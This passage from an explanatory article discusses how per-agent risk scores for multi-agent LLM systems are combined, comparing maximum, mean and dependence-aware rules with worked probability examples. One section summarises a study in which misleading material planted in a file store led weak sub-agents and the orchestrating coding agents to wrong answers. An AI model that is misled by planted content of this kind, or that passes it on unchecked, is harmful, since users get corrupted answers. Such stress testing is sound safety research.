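# Combining the risks of individual AI agents into one system risk score: maximum, mean and interaction-dependent rules

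## What does it mean to combine agents' risks into one score?

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model chooses actions and carries them out through software tools. A multi-agent system is a set of agents that pass work to one another. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a company hiring an employee, in which an HR agent processes the hire, IT agents provide access to accounts, and finance agents set up the pay. A system risk score is a single number for how likely the whole system is to cause harm, or how much harm to expect from it.

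A common way to get a single risk score for a system of agents is to assess each agent alone and then merge the results with a function called an aggregation rule. The simplest rules take the worst agent's score or the average of all the scores. More demanding rules also use information about how the agents' failures depend on one another. This division draws on reliability engineering, financial risk theory and the mathematics of aggregation functions rather than on a single founding text.

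People want one number so that they can decide how much testing a system needs, compare systems, and judge whether a risk is acceptable. Banks sort their models into risk tiers and require more testing in the higher ones, and *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) extends the practice to agents. In its simulated inventory of 17 agents, a trade-execution agent scores 35.2 out of a possible 38 and has to pass adversarial tests before it may run, while an agent that reads audit logs scores 3.2 and needs only a check of its outputs. The score in *AURA* (2025), a framework for assessing agents' autonomy, has a normalised form so that one threshold can serve different systems. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) gathers the estimates for all assessed risks into a report card, which decision-makers weigh against their acceptance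 criteria.

Testing one agent alone leaves out the other agents in the system. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, point out that developers build and test AI systems in isolation even though the systems will interact, and that errors tolerable in one agent can compound across a network. Reid and colleagues likewise argue that a collection of safe agents is not necessarily safe.

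### Four kinds of score

"Risk score" can mean four different quantities, and a calculation that suits one of them can be meaningless for another.

A probability of failure is the chance that an agent gets a task wrong, which is how Ganguly, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2026) define an agent's error risk in *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*. Adding the agents' probabilities gives the expected number of failing agents, and averaging them gives the failure rate of an agent picked at random. Multiplying them gives the probability that all the agents fail, provided the failures are independent. In practice the figure usually comes from a test, so an agent that fails 2 of 100 trials gets a score of 0.02. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 79 percent relied mainly or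 wholly on such pass–fail proportions. They object to calling these proportions probabilities because most benchmarks report them without a margin of error or any adjustment for conditions of use. For 2 failures in 100 trials, the exact 95 percent confidence interval is wide, from about 0.2 to 7 percent.

An expected loss is the sum of each harm's probability times its size, in dollars or some other unit. If a system's loss is the sum of its agents' losses, its expected loss is the sum of their expected losses, even when the agents' failures are related. Expected losses are therefore easy to combine, but they are hard to estimate. Yu and colleagues roughly estimate the yearly copyright liability of a mid-sized platform running GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model. They multiply five factors, of which only the first, a benchmark failure rate of 0.6 percent, comes from testing the model. For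 the rest, they suppose that about 1 percent of queries are relevant attacks, that about 0.2 percent of infringements lead to litigation, that the platform handles 3.6 million queries a year, and that damages average about $31,600. The result is on the order of $10,000 a year.

A severity level describes how bad a harm would be if it happened, not how likely it is. Levels measured as quantities, such as dollars lost, can be added and averaged directly, but levels are often labels such as "minor" or "severe". *AI Harmonics* (2025), a framework built around harms to people, treats these labels only as a ranking, because there may be no meaningful distance between a psychological, a financial and a physical harm. Averaging labels requires assigning numbers to them first. Yu and colleagues do this in a test of chatbots' answers to teenagers in mental distress, where experts converted the clinical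 levels 0, 1, 2 and 3 into the weights 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1. Any average of these weights therefore depends on the experts' judgement that the top level is two and a half times as bad as the one below it.

An ordinal rating gives only an order. Marichal (2009), in *Aggregation functions for decision making*, uses the example of a five-step air-quality scale and notes that the labels 1, 7, 8, 15 and 23 would serve as well as 1 to 5. Changing the labels in this way can change which of two systems has the higher mean. Suppose that higher ratings are riskier, that three agents in one system all have a rating of 2, and that three agents in another have ratings of 1, 3 and 3. The means are 2 and 2.33, so the second system looks riskier. With Marichal's other labels the means become 7 and 5.67, so the first system looks riskier, although the order of the agents' ratings is the same. The maximum is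 higher for the second system with either set of labels. Marichal and Mesiar (2009), in *Meaningful aggregation functions mapping ordinal scales into an ordinal scale*, show more generally that the arithmetic mean is ruled out on an ordinal scale, while the median, the maximum and the other order statistics (values picked by their rank) are allowed.

Some assessors multiply ratings to score risk. One AI company's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), scores hazards from 1 to 64 by multiplying likelihood, severity and observability. Narayanan and Nagaraj multiply an impact rating from 1 to 10 by an autonomy rating from 1 to 5 as a step towards assigning their tiers. The standard criticism, made in a medical-physics report, the *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (2026), is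 that unless the steps between ratings have a definite size, products and phrases like "twice the risk" have no formal validity, and very different hazards can share one product. On Narayanan and Nagaraj's scales, an agent with impact 10 and a human who can step in (autonomy 2) scores 20, the same as an agent with impact 4 whose actions nobody reviews (autonomy 5).

Some statisticians, however, accept calculations with ordinal numbers as long as the conclusions don't go beyond what the scale supports, according to *Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation* (2021), a study of how to score search engines. An organization may well be able to use a product of ratings to sort agents, if people check that the resulting order is sensible, but the product doesn't measure the amount of harm. From here on, per-agent risk means a probability of failure or an expected loss.

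### A few terms from probability

Two agents fail *independently* if learning that one has failed doesn't change the other's probability of failing. The *joint distribution* gives a probability for every combination of agents failing and not failing. Three agents have eight combinations, whose probabilities must sum to one, so seven numbers are needed to specify the distribution. The agents' individual failure probabilities provide three of these numbers, leaving four undetermined. With 17 agents, 131,054 are undetermined.

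Two further terms describe the high end of a range of losses. *Value at risk* at the 95 percent level is the 95th percentile of the loss, the smallest amount that the loss has at least a 95 percent chance of staying at or below. *Expected shortfall* at the same level is the average loss in the worst 5 percent of cases. Almen and Dentcheva (2025), in *Fair Risk Optimization of Distributed Systems*, call it Average Value-at-Risk. For example, a system that loses nothing in 94 percent of runs, $10 in 4 percent and $100 in 2 percent has an expected loss of $2.40 and a value at risk of $10. The worst 5 percent of runs are the 2 percent that lose $100 and 3 percent that lose $10, so the expected shortfall is $46.

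### Which failures bring the system down

Knowing which agents failed does not settle whether the system failed. Reliability engineers connect the two with a *structure function*, which assigns a state of the whole system to every combination of states of its parts. Write 1 for an agent that fails on a given run and 0 for one that does not. Three cases cover a lot of ground:

- Any failure is fatal. The system's state is the maximum of the agents' states. A chain in which each agent acts on the previous agent's output, with nobody checking, is close to this.
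- All must fail. The system's state is the minimum. Three reviewers who can each block a payment form such a system, if the harm is that a bad payment goes through.
- At least *k* of *n* must fail. When three agents vote and the majority decides, *k* is 2.

Engineers usually write 1 for a working part rather than a failed one. The minimum then describes a system that fails when any part fails, and the maximum describes one that fails only when every part fails, as in *Towards the Formal Performance Analysis of Multistate Coherent Systems* (2021). Their *k* also counts working parts rather than failed ones. In *Reliability of Series and Parallel Systems with Correlated Nodes* (2016), a *k*-of-*n* system needs *k* working parts, so it fails when *n* − *k* + 1 parts fail. A two-of-three system fails at the second failure under either count, but a system that needs two of its five parts to work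 fails only at the fourth.

The maximum in the first case is taken over the agents' outcomes in a single run, whereas the maximum rule is applied to their failure probabilities. The two generally give different answers because different agents can fail in different runs. The probability that at least one agent fails is between the largest per-agent probability and the sum of all of them, capped at one.

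The structure function misses some harms entirely. *EAIR* (2026), a taxonomy of interaction risks among companies' agents, gives the example of a support agent and a retention agent that each pay out compensation within their own permissions but together exceed the company's cap. If the cap is $100 and each agent pays $60, the total is $20 over the cap, although each agent passes its own test. Every entry is therefore 0, and a standard structure function returns "no failure" whenever every part is sound. Because no way of merging the per-agent scores can supply the cap, an assessor has to add it as a condition on the whole run.

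### Averaging functions

The maximum and the mean are both *averaging functions*, meaning that their value always lies between the smallest and the largest of their inputs. *RiskRank* (Mezei and Sarlin, 2016) uses this definition for its measure of linked financial risk. Weighted means, the median and the minimum are also averaging functions, and the maximum is the highest value such a function can give. Marichal calls these functions internal and names two other kinds. A *conjunctive* function, such as the product of several probabilities, never exceeds its smallest input. A *disjunctive* function, such as the probability that at least one agent fails, never falls below its largest input.

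It follows from the definition that no averaging function can give a system a higher risk than its worst agent has, or a lower one than its best. If every agent has the same risk, the function returns that risk for three agents and for three hundred. Mezei and Sarlin want this property, and they hold it against the product that it drops below all its inputs. They are right if the aim is a representative value. If the aim is the probability that something goes wrong somewhere, then staying inside the range is an assumption about the system, and someone has to defend it. (*RiskRank* itself draws on the Choquet integral, a kind of average that puts weights on groups of inputs as well as on single ones.)

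### Two orders of work

Almen and Dentcheva describe two ways to calculate a system's total risk. An assessor can combine the agents' outcomes in each scenario and then measure the risk of the combined outcome, or measure each agent's risk and then combine the measurements. This distinction comes from systemic risk theory, much of which was developed for banks, and it applies to every rule for combining risks.

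The second route, measuring each agent's risk before combining, loses information about whether agents fail together. Suppose two agents each cause a loss of $100 in 5 percent of runs. In system X they always fail in the same runs, and in system Y they never do. If outcomes are combined first, X loses $200 in 5 percent of runs and Y loses $100 in 10 percent, so the expected shortfall over the worst 5 percent of runs is $200 for X and $100 for Y. If risk is measured first, each agent has an expected shortfall of $100 in both systems, so any rule that uses only those two figures gives X and Y the same score. Adding them gives $200, twice the correct figure for Y, and averaging them gives $100, half the correct figure for X. The order makes no difference if the measure is expected loss and the combination is a sum, since both systems then score $10 either way.

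So the first route needs the joint distribution, or at least records of all the agents in the same runs. The second needs only a risk figure from each agent's owner. Almen and Dentcheva recommend it where the underlying data are confidential, as they may well be when the agents come from different vendors. *Central limit theorems for vector-valued composite functionals with smoothing and applications* (Chen, Dentcheva and colleagues, 2025) notes that most practical approaches to systemic risk take this second route and combine the components' risks, although it is well known that risk is not additive.

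*On Risk Evaluation and Control of Distributed Multi-agent Systems* (2024), from the same institute, compares the approaches on a communication network problem. Combining the agents' outcomes before measuring risk gave a less conservative risk figure and a substantially better solution than combining their individual risks. The agents were units of an engineered network, so the result doesn't show how large the gain would be for language models.

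The maximum rule and the mean rule both take the second route, and one of Almen and Dentcheva's formulas contains them both:

system risk = (1 − κ) × (weighted mean of the agents' risks) + κ × (average risk of the worst share α of agents)

The formula gives the mean rule when κ = 0, and the maximum rule when κ = 1 and α is no larger than the worst agent's weight. Settings in between serve the formula's original purpose, which was to penalise a system in which a few agents carry much more risk than the rest. No setting accounts for whether the agents fail together.

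### Four meanings of "coherence"

Rules that account for how agents interact are called *interaction-dependent* or *coherence-dependent*. Coherence here means how consistent the agents' behaviour is with one another's. It is not necessarily good, since agents that copy one another's mistakes are also highly coherent. *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (2025) cites simulations in which interacting language models showed coordination, imitation and drift that the performance of the separate models did not predict.

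Neighbouring fields use the word for other things. A *coherent risk measure* satisfies four axioms, which Almen and Dentcheva set out. First, if losses are at least as high in every scenario, so is the risk. Second, adding a guaranteed loss of $10 adds $10 to the risk. Third, doubling every loss doubles the risk. Fourth, the risk of a weighted average of two positions is never higher than the same weighted average of their risks. Expected shortfall satisfies all four axioms, but value at risk can violate the fourth.

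In reliability theory, a system is *coherent* if its structure function is well behaved. *Rational expectations as a tool for predicting failure* (2021) gives three conditions: the system works when all its parts work and fails when they all fail, a part's failure never makes the system better, and every part can affect whether the system works. The compensation example breaks the first condition.

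Probabilities are *coherent*, in Bruno de Finetti's sense, if they can all hold together. *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (Kotawala, 2026) shows how agents can jointly violate this. For example, one agent gives a Republican win a probability of 0.6 and another gives a Democratic win 0.6. Each figure is possible alone, but they add up to 1.2, above the maximum of 1. In one of the paper's tests, four specialists each judged one of four mutually exclusive outcomes, and their probabilities summed to 2.50.

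### Three agents and three rules

Agents A, B and C work on the same task. In tests of each agent alone, A fails with probability 0.02, B with probability 0.05 and C with probability 0.10. Those figures leave open which combinations of failures cause harm, and they leave open the four remaining numbers of the joint distribution. The three rules deal with the gap in different ways:

- **Maximum rule:** the system risk is the largest of the three probabilities.
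- **Mean rule:** the system risk is the average of the three, with equal weights unless there is a reason to weight them.
- **Interaction-dependent rule:** the system risk is a function of the three probabilities and of how the failures depend on one another, which with complete information means the joint distribution and the structure function.

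## When does the riskiest agent determine the system's risk?

The maximum rule takes the riskiest agent's score as the system's score. For agents A, B and C, which fail with probabilities 0.02, 0.05 and 0.10, the rule gives a system risk of 0.10. The usual argument for it, the weakest-link argument, is that if any agent's failure brings the system down, the system can't be safer than its worst agent.

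That premise shows only that the system can't be safer than C. It can be less safe, because A and B may fail in runs where C does not. The argument does hold for a single run, where the state of an any-failure system is the maximum of the agents' states X₁, X₂, …, Xₙ. That maximum also equals 1 − (1 − X₁)(1 − X₂)…(1 − Xₙ). Hillier's operations research textbook gives both expressions, for parts that work rather than parts that fail, and explains that they agree because each X is either 0 or 1. They no longer agree when probabilities replace the Xs. For the three agents, the maximum is 0.10 and the product expression gives 0.162.

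### How far the true figure can be from the maximum

The any-failure probability is at least the largest per-agent risk and at most the sum of all the per-agent risks. Every run in which C fails is a run in which at least one agent fails, so the any-failure probability is at least C's risk, 0.10. The same reasoning applies to each agent, and the largest per-agent risk gives the highest of these lower bounds.

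The upper bound comes from adding up the agents' failures. If A fails in 20 of 1,000 runs, B in 50 and C in 100, the total is 170. That total counts a run twice if two agents fail in it, so at most 170 runs have a failure. This is called the union bound, or Boole's inequality.

Both ends of the range are possible. Suppose each run comes with a random number between 0 and 1, and A fails when it is below 0.02, B when it is below 0.05 and C when it is below 0.10. Each agent has the right failure probability, and at least one fails in 10 percent of runs. If A instead fails below 0.02, B between 0.02 and 0.07, and C between 0.07 and 0.17, the per-agent risks are the same, but at least one agent fails in 17 percent of runs. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), which deals with certifying chains of AI agents, uses constructions like these to prove that per-agent figures alone cannot give tighter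 bounds. Narrowing the range takes further information, such as how often each pair of agents fails together.

Independence is one kind of further information. If the agents fail independently, the probability that none fails is the product of their probabilities of not failing:

any-failure probability = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

Engineers use this formula for a series system, which fails when any part fails. Such a system is less reliable than its least reliable part (*Degradation Analysis of Probabilistic Parallel Choice Systems*, 2014). For A, B and C, the product is 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.838, so the probability that at least one fails is 0.162, close to the top of the range from 0.10 to 0.17. When failures are rare and independent, two seldom occur in the same run (here in 0.8 percent of runs), so the sum double-counts very little.

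The gap between the maximum and the system's actual risk widens as agents are added. If ten independent agents each fail 1 percent of the time, the probability that at least one fails is 9.6 percent, while the maximum is 1 percent. With a hundred such agents, that probability rises to 63 percent and the maximum is still 1 percent.

Agents' failures may well be positively related, in which case the product formula overestimates the system's risk. Huseby and Dahl show this for series systems in *STK3405*, a course at the University of Oslo. They also show that the formula underestimates the risk when the system fails only if every part fails, and that for systems in general nobody can say in advance whether the estimate will be too high or too low. With two agents, the probability that both fail is the product of their risks plus the covariance of their failures. If the covariance is positive,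 the agents fail in the same run more often than independent agents would, so fewer runs contain a failure. If the failures of A, B and C are positively related, the true system risk therefore lies between 0.10 and 0.162.

Ordinary amounts of dependence don't bring the probability that at least one part fails down near the maximum of the individual probabilities. Suppose twenty parts each fail when a normally distributed stress exceeds 2.5 standard deviations, which happens 0.6 percent of the time. If the stresses on every two parts have a correlation of 0.75, which is high, the probability that at least one part fails is 4.2 percent. The product formula, which assumes independence, gives 11.7 percent, nearly three times too high, while the maximum gives 0.6 percent, nearly seven times too low.

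When one agent's risk is much larger than the others' combined, the maximum is a good approximation of the system's risk, regardless of how the agents' failures are related. An assessor can recognise this situation from the scores alone. For example, if the risks are 0.10, 0.002 and 0.001, the probability that at least one agent fails is between 0.10 and 0.103. But if *n* agents all have the same risk, the maximum can be too low by a factor of up to *n*.

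### When the maximum is exact

For an any-failure system, the following always holds:

any-failure probability = C's risk + probability that A or B fails while C does not

The maximum equals the system risk when the last term is zero, which means that C fails whenever A or B fails. This could happen if all three agents do the same kind of task and C is the least able, so that every case too hard for A or B is also too hard for C. The condition is strong. If half of A's failures occur in runs where C succeeds, the system risk is at least 0.11. Anyone with records of the same runs for all the agents can check the condition by counting the runs in which the riskiest agent succeeded and another failed.

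All of this assumes that any one agent's failure brings down the system. If harm requires every agent to fail, the system risk can't exceed the smallest per-agent risk, which is 0.02 in the example, so the maximum is at least five times too high. The maximum can also overstate the risk of a majority vote, which survives some single failures. Whether the maximum is cautious, as people sometimes describe it, depends on the structure function. When any failure brings down the system, the maximum is the lowest system risk consistent with the agents' scores.

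### Why no average can count agents

The maximum doesn't grow with the number of agents because it is an averaging function. Every average returns the common score when all the agents have the same risk, a property called *idempotency*, so changing the weights or switching to another average won't change this. *On the formal definition of average function for interval data* (2026) shows that, conversely, any idempotent function that never falls when one of its inputs rises is an average.

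To see why, suppose the inputs of such a function range from 0.02 to 0.10. Lowering them all to 0.02 can't raise the result and makes it 0.02, so the original result was at least 0.02. Raising them all to 0.10 can't lower the result and makes it 0.10, so the original result was at most 0.10.

A rule that returns 9.6 percent for ten agents at 1 percent therefore isn't an average of any kind. It is what Marichal calls a disjunctive function. The maximum is the only function that is both averaging and disjunctive.

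If approval depends on the score under the maximum rule, a company can benefit from splitting up an agent even when this doesn't reduce the risk. Suppose it replaces one agent that fails 9.6 percent of the time with ten smaller ones that each fail 1 percent of the time, independently, and any failure is still fatal. The probability of harm is still 9.6 percent, but the score drops from 9.6 percent to 1 percent.

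### Questions that the maximum does answer

The maximum is the right calculation for some questions that aren't about the probability of a system failure.

One quantity that the riskiest agent determines is the largest possible single harm. If agents A, B and C can lose at most $1,000, $5,000 and $200,000 respectively, then no single agent can lose more than $200,000. This limit requires no assumptions about probability or dependence. The total loss could still reach $206,000 if all three agents lose their maximum amounts in one run.

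The maximum also suits ordinal ratings, because it doesn't depend on which numbers stand for the ratings. A large company can take the highest rating in each department and then the highest of those, and the result is the same as taking the highest across all agents. For scales on which the zero point and unit are conventions, as with temperature, Marichal finds that only the minimum and the maximum treat all inputs alike, never fall when an input rises, stay consistent when the zero point or unit changes, and allow this kind of regrouping. The plain mean can give a different result after regrouping. With A and B in one department and C in another, the mean of the department means is 0.0675, while the mean of the three agents is 0.057. The product formula allows regrouping, but it needs actual probabilities.

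The maximum is also enough to check a limit on each agent, such as "no agent may fail more than 2 percent of the time", because all the agents meet the limit exactly when the one with the largest score does. But a limit on each agent is much weaker than the same limit on the system. If ten independent agents each fail 2 percent of the time, the probability that at least one fails is 18 percent. Guaranteeing 2 percent for the whole system without knowing how the failures are related requires individual limits that add up to no more than 2 percent, such as 0.2 percent for each of the ten agents.

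### The largest loss in a run

When agents cause losses of different sizes, the maximum of their risk scores can differ from the risk of the largest loss in a run, though the two are easy to confuse. Suppose each of two agents loses $100 in 4 percent of runs and nothing in the rest, and they never both lose money in the same run. Each agent's value at risk at the 95 percent level is $0, because it loses nothing in 96 percent of runs, so the maximum of the two scores is also $0. But 8 percent of runs include a $100 loss, so the value at risk of the largest loss is $100 at the same level.

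In *Risk-Sensitive Agent Compositions*, Shabadi and Alur (2025) choose among possible teams of agents by the risk of the largest loss among each team's agents. They represent a job as a diagram of points joined by arrows, where each arrow is an agent and each path from start to finish is a team that can do the whole job. In one example, a drone has to reach a room by passing through one of two others, with a separate agent flying each leg. An agent's loss is higher the closer it brings the drone to an obstacle, and a path's loss is the larger of the losses on its two legs. In another example, agents fetch data and write a script to plot it, and the loss is the amount of information an agent makes up. Shabadi and Alur consider the maximum natural for violations of safety, fairness or privacy, and the sum natural for costs.

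The user chooses a *risk budget* α, such as 10 percent. The aim is to find the path with the lowest value at risk for its largest loss:

minimise, over all paths, VaR_α( max(L₁, …, Lₘ) )

In other words, they look for the path with the smallest loss level that all its agents stay within, with probability at least 1 − α. Testing every path would work, but the number of paths can grow exponentially with the number of agents. Their algorithm, BucketedVaR, splits the budget among the agents instead:

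1. Divide α into equal portions, say 100 portions of 0.1 percent.
2. Go through the map from start to finish. At each point, and for each amount of budget spent so far, try every agent that leads there and every split of that amount between this agent and the earlier ones.
3. Run the agent many times, starting from the situations in which the earlier agents ended. Find the loss that it exceeds no more often than its share of the budget allows, and take the larger of this loss and the figure for the earlier agents.
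4. Keep the lowest result, along with the path that produced it.

The split is valid by the union bound. If one agent exceeds $50 in 8 percent of runs and another in 2 percent, at least one exceeds $50 in no more than 10 percent of runs. An even split of 5 percent each would also be valid, but the riskier agent's figure would then have to be above $50, so the algorithm searches for a good split.

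The final figure is still a maximum of per-agent scores, but the method accounts for the number of agents by making those scores stricter. The agents share one budget of 10 percent, whereas a plain maximum would give each of them the full 10 percent. If a failure counts as a loss of 1 and a success as 0, agents A, B and C need budgets of 2, 5 and 10 percent. Together they need 17 percent, so a shared budget of 10 percent can't guarantee a run without failures. The team would seem to fit that budget exactly under the plain maximum.

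The union bound holds however the losses are related, so with enough test runs the figure is never too low. If the losses are independent, it is also not much too high. When the agents' shares of the budget α are α₁, α₂ and so on, the probability that all of the independent losses stay within the figure is (1 − α₁)(1 − α₂)…, which is less than 1 − α + α²/2. With a 10 percent budget, someone who asks for the 90th percentile gets, at worst, the 90.5th percentile of the best path's loss, given enough test runs and fine enough portions. If the losses rise and fall together, the figure can be far too high, and a worse path can get a lower figure than a good path made up of closely related agents.

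Shabadi and Alur argue that assuming independence is reasonable because safety, fairness and privacy losses depend on how an agent behaves, not on whether it completes its task. I expect this to hold better for drones than for language models. Two agents built on the same model may both tend to make up information, and made-up information is the loss in the data-plotting example.

The algorithm chose the same path as an exhaustive search in all four simulated control tasks, which used agents trained by reinforcement learning. With a budget of 10 percent, its estimates held in 89.8 to 91.2 percent of 10,000 fresh runs, against a target of 90 percent. In a task about carrying boxes on limited battery power, it estimated the value at risk at 176 time steps, compared with 175 from the exhaustive search. It split the budget unevenly among agents, with shares ranging from 0 to 2.3 percent for the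 eight agents on a route through 16 rooms.

Shabadi and Alur also tried correlated artificial losses and found the estimates reasonable up to a correlation setting of 0.5. But the correlation between two agents' losses in their set-up is the square of the setting, so 0.5 gives a correlation of only 0.25. None of the tests used language models.

### Strong agents with weaker helpers

Commercial coding tools such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex let a strong model, the orchestrator, hand work to cheaper sub-agents. In *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, Wang and Mannby (2026) tested how this delegation affects the system's risk. They used both products and a small program of their own, which they ran with several combinations of models. The systems answered 180 questions about fictional facts from a store of files that contained both the correct record and misleading material.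 A question counted as a failure if the system got it right without the misleading material and wrong with it.

| Test | Strong agent alone | Weak agent alone | Strong agent with weak sub-agent | Strong agent with equally strong sub-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, easier test | 1/180 | 22/180 | 20/180 | 0/180 |
| Claude Code, harder test | 1/180 | 136/180 | 75/180 | 0/180 |
| Codex | 0/180 | 58/180 | 44/180 | 1/180 |
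| Own program | 0/540 | – | 553/900 | 11/540 |

Strong agents that read the files themselves failed in 2 of 1,080 trials, but these trials come from the tests in which they did well alone. With other misleading material they did much worse, and in one Codex test the strong agent alone failed on 172 of 180 questions. Delegation caused no failures in either product on the 180 questions when the store held nothing misleading. In the program, five pairings with a weaker sub-agent failed on 92 to 148 of 180 questions, while three pairings of a model with itself failed on 1 to 6.

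Wang and Mannby conclude that a system's safety largely tracks that of its least safe model, which is the maximum rule stated in terms of safety instead of risk. Under this rule, each system should fail as often as its weak agent does alone. That would be 12.2 percent on the easier Claude Code test, where the observed rate was 11.1 percent, and 32.2 percent for Codex, where the observed rate was 24.4 percent. On the harder Claude Code test, the rule predicts 75.6 percent but the system failed on 41.7 percent, so the rule greatly overestimates the risk there. The result also suggests that these are not any-failure systems, because an any-failure system can't fail less often than its worst agent. The orchestrator must have avoided many of the errors that the weak agent made alone.

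The individual questions fit the weakest-link account less well than the totals do. In the easier Claude Code test, the system failed on only 5 of the 22 questions that the weak agent had failed alone, and on 15 that the weak agent had answered correctly. If the two sets of failures were unrelated, the expected overlap would be 2.4 questions. The overlap was 20 of 58 in Codex, with 14.2 expected, and 57 of 136 in the harder Claude Code test, with 56.7 expected. Only the Codex overlap was significantly above chance. Some of the mismatch is noise, since repeated measurements of the same question disagreed 13 percent of the time. Some may also come from different instructions. The weak agent had to choose between two answers when working alone, but an orchestrator usually asked it to summarise what the files contained, so its score when working alone may not reflect its risk in the system.

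These results also cannot distinguish the maximum rule from the product formula. When one agent's risk is 1 in 180 and the other's is 22 in 180, the maximum rule gives 12.2 percent, the product formula 12.7 percent and the sum 12.8 percent. Telling them apart would require a system with several agents of similar risk.

The orchestrator's score also changed when it relied on a sub-agent's reports. In the harder Claude Code test, 96 of the sub-agent's 180 reports kept the information that should have raised suspicion, but the system still failed in 21 of those cases. The same orchestrator failed once in 180 when it read the files itself. Its score when tested alone did not predict how it would handle a report from another agent.

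Wang and Mannby's simulated chain, in which a worker reports to a final agent that never sees the source, comes closest to a pure weakest-link system. Across five models in the final position, the final agent repeated a misled worker's error in 751 of 757 trials. When the final agent also received the source, it made no errors in 780 trials, although the workers were misled as often as before. The per-agent scores are the same in both arrangements, so the maximum rule would give both the same system risk. In a working coding-agent system, adding a verifier that was warned only that the files might be unreliable cut failures from 15 in 40 to 1 in 40. The maximum rule can't reflect this improvement, because adding an agent never lowers the highest score.

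## When is the average the right summary?

For agents A, B and C, the mean rule gives a system risk of (0.02 + 0.05 + 0.10) / 3, or about 0.057. This is the expected number of failures per run, 0.17, divided by the number of agents. It is lower than the probability that at least one agent fails, which is 0.10 or more.

The average number of failures per run is exactly 0.17, even if the agents tend to fail together. A run in which two agents fail counts twice, which is correct when counting failures rather than bad runs. This double counting is why 0.17 was only an upper bound on the probability that at least one agent fails in a run.

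This is a case of *linearity of expectation*, which says that the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values. If Lᵢ is agent i's loss in a run, then:

E[L₁ + L₂ + … + Lₙ] = E[L₁] + E[L₂] + … + E[Lₙ]

The expected total loss equals the sum of the agents' expected losses, even if the losses aren't independent. Lehman, Leighton and Meyer prove this in *Linearity of Expectation* by rearranging terms. The expected total loss is a sum over all possible outcomes of a run, where each outcome contributes its probability times the total loss. Adding up each agent's contributions first, and then adding across agents, gives the same result. In their example, *n* men get their hats back in random order after a dinner. Each man has a 1/*n* chance of getting his own hat, so on average one man does, for any *n*. These events aren't independent, since if all but one of the men have their own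 hats, the last man must too.

The two extreme arrangements of A, B and C show this. If A fails only when B does, and B only when C does, then 2 percent of runs have three failures, 3 percent have two and 5 percent have one, which averages 0.06 + 0.06 + 0.05 = 0.17 failures per run. If no two agents fail together, 17 percent of runs have exactly one failure, so the average is again 0.17.

Marichal gives a definition, usually credited to the mathematician Oscar Chisini, that explains the division by *n*. A mean is the value that could replace every input without changing a chosen total. If the total is the sum, this value is the ordinary mean, so three agents that each fail 5.67 percent of the time would produce as many failures as A, B and C. Other totals have other means. For example, three independent agents that each fail 5.72 percent of the time would have the same probability of no failures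 as A, B and C. An assessor who averages scores should therefore be able to say which total the average preserves.

### When the expected total is enough

The mean rule is appropriate if the harms add up and share a unit, and if the decision depends on a long-run total or a rate.

Harms often add up. If two agents each send a mistaken $50 refund, the loss is $100. But if two agents leak the same customer file, the second leak may do little further harm, so the sum overstates the total harm. The sum can also understate it, as when two compensation payments together exceed a company's cap.

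Risk scores need a common unit before they are added, which is easy to overlook when the scores are probabilities. Adding probabilities of failure treats a wrong refund and a wrong medical dose as equally bad. Expected losses in dollars avoid this, although people may disagree about the dollar value of a wrong dose.

Banks make a decision that depends on the long-run total when they budget for loan losses. In *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005), the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision explains that banks treat expected losses as a cost of doing business and cover them through prices and provisions. They hold capital for losses above the expected level, which are rare but can be very large. Similarly, a company can budget for mistaken refunds using only the expected loss, but it needs more information to know whether one bad month could ruin it.

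Over many runs, the total number of failures is usually close to its expected value. In 10,000 runs, A, B and C should produce about 1,700 failures. Assuming one run doesn't affect another, the standard deviation is about 40 if the agents fail independently, and about 57 if A fails only when B does and B fails only when C does. Even with the larger standard deviation, the total is within 7 percent of 1,700 about 95 percent of the time. The range would be wider if something affected many runs at once, such as a faulty model update.

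### What the mean leaves out

The mean doesn't reflect how many agents there are. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a chapter of an engineering textbook, describes a car with a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of killing someone through a technical fault. If the maker sells 1,000 of these cars, the expected number of deaths is 0.01 a year. If it sells 10 million, the expected number is 100 a year, although each car is as safe as before. Similarly, a company that runs a hundred copies of A, B and C still has a mean of 0.057, but it should expect 17 failures each time all of them run.

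Adding a harmless agent lowers the mean without reducing the expected number of failures. Suppose a fourth agent, D, formats the final report and never fails. The mean drops from 0.057 to 0.0425, while the expected number of failures stays at 0.17. If D instead fails 3 percent of the time, the expected number of failures rises to 0.20, but the mean still falls from 0.057 to 0.05 because D's risk is below the previous average. Removing A from the original three agents reduces the expected number of failures to 0.15 but raises the mean to 0.075. A company that has to keep its mean below a limit therefore has a reason to add safe agents that it doesn't need.

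In a mean, many safe agents can also offset a dangerous one. If nine agents never fail and one fails 90 percent of the time, the mean is 0.09, the same as for ten agents that each fail 9 percent of the time. Both systems produce 0.9 failures per run on average, so the mean is correct as a measure of the expected total. But the operator of the first system could eliminate all failures by replacing one agent, and the mean doesn't show this.

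Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, had a similar concern when scoring single agents. They measured the consistency, robustness, predictability and safety of agents built on 15 models, but averaged only the first three to get an overall score. They left safety out because an average could obscure the risk from an agent that behaves safely 99 percent of the time and causes catastrophic harm in the other 1 percent. Their safety score is 1 minus the product of a violation's probability and its average severity, so this agent would get 0.99. If its other three scores were each 0.80, including safety would raise its overall score from 0.80 to about 0.85.

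But the safety score is itself based on an average. An agent that commits minor violations (severity 0.25) in 4 percent of tasks also scores 0.99. Reporting safety separately prevents good scores on other measures from offsetting a poor safety score, but readers need separate figures for the frequency and severity of violations to tell these two agents apart.

### Sums, rates and weights

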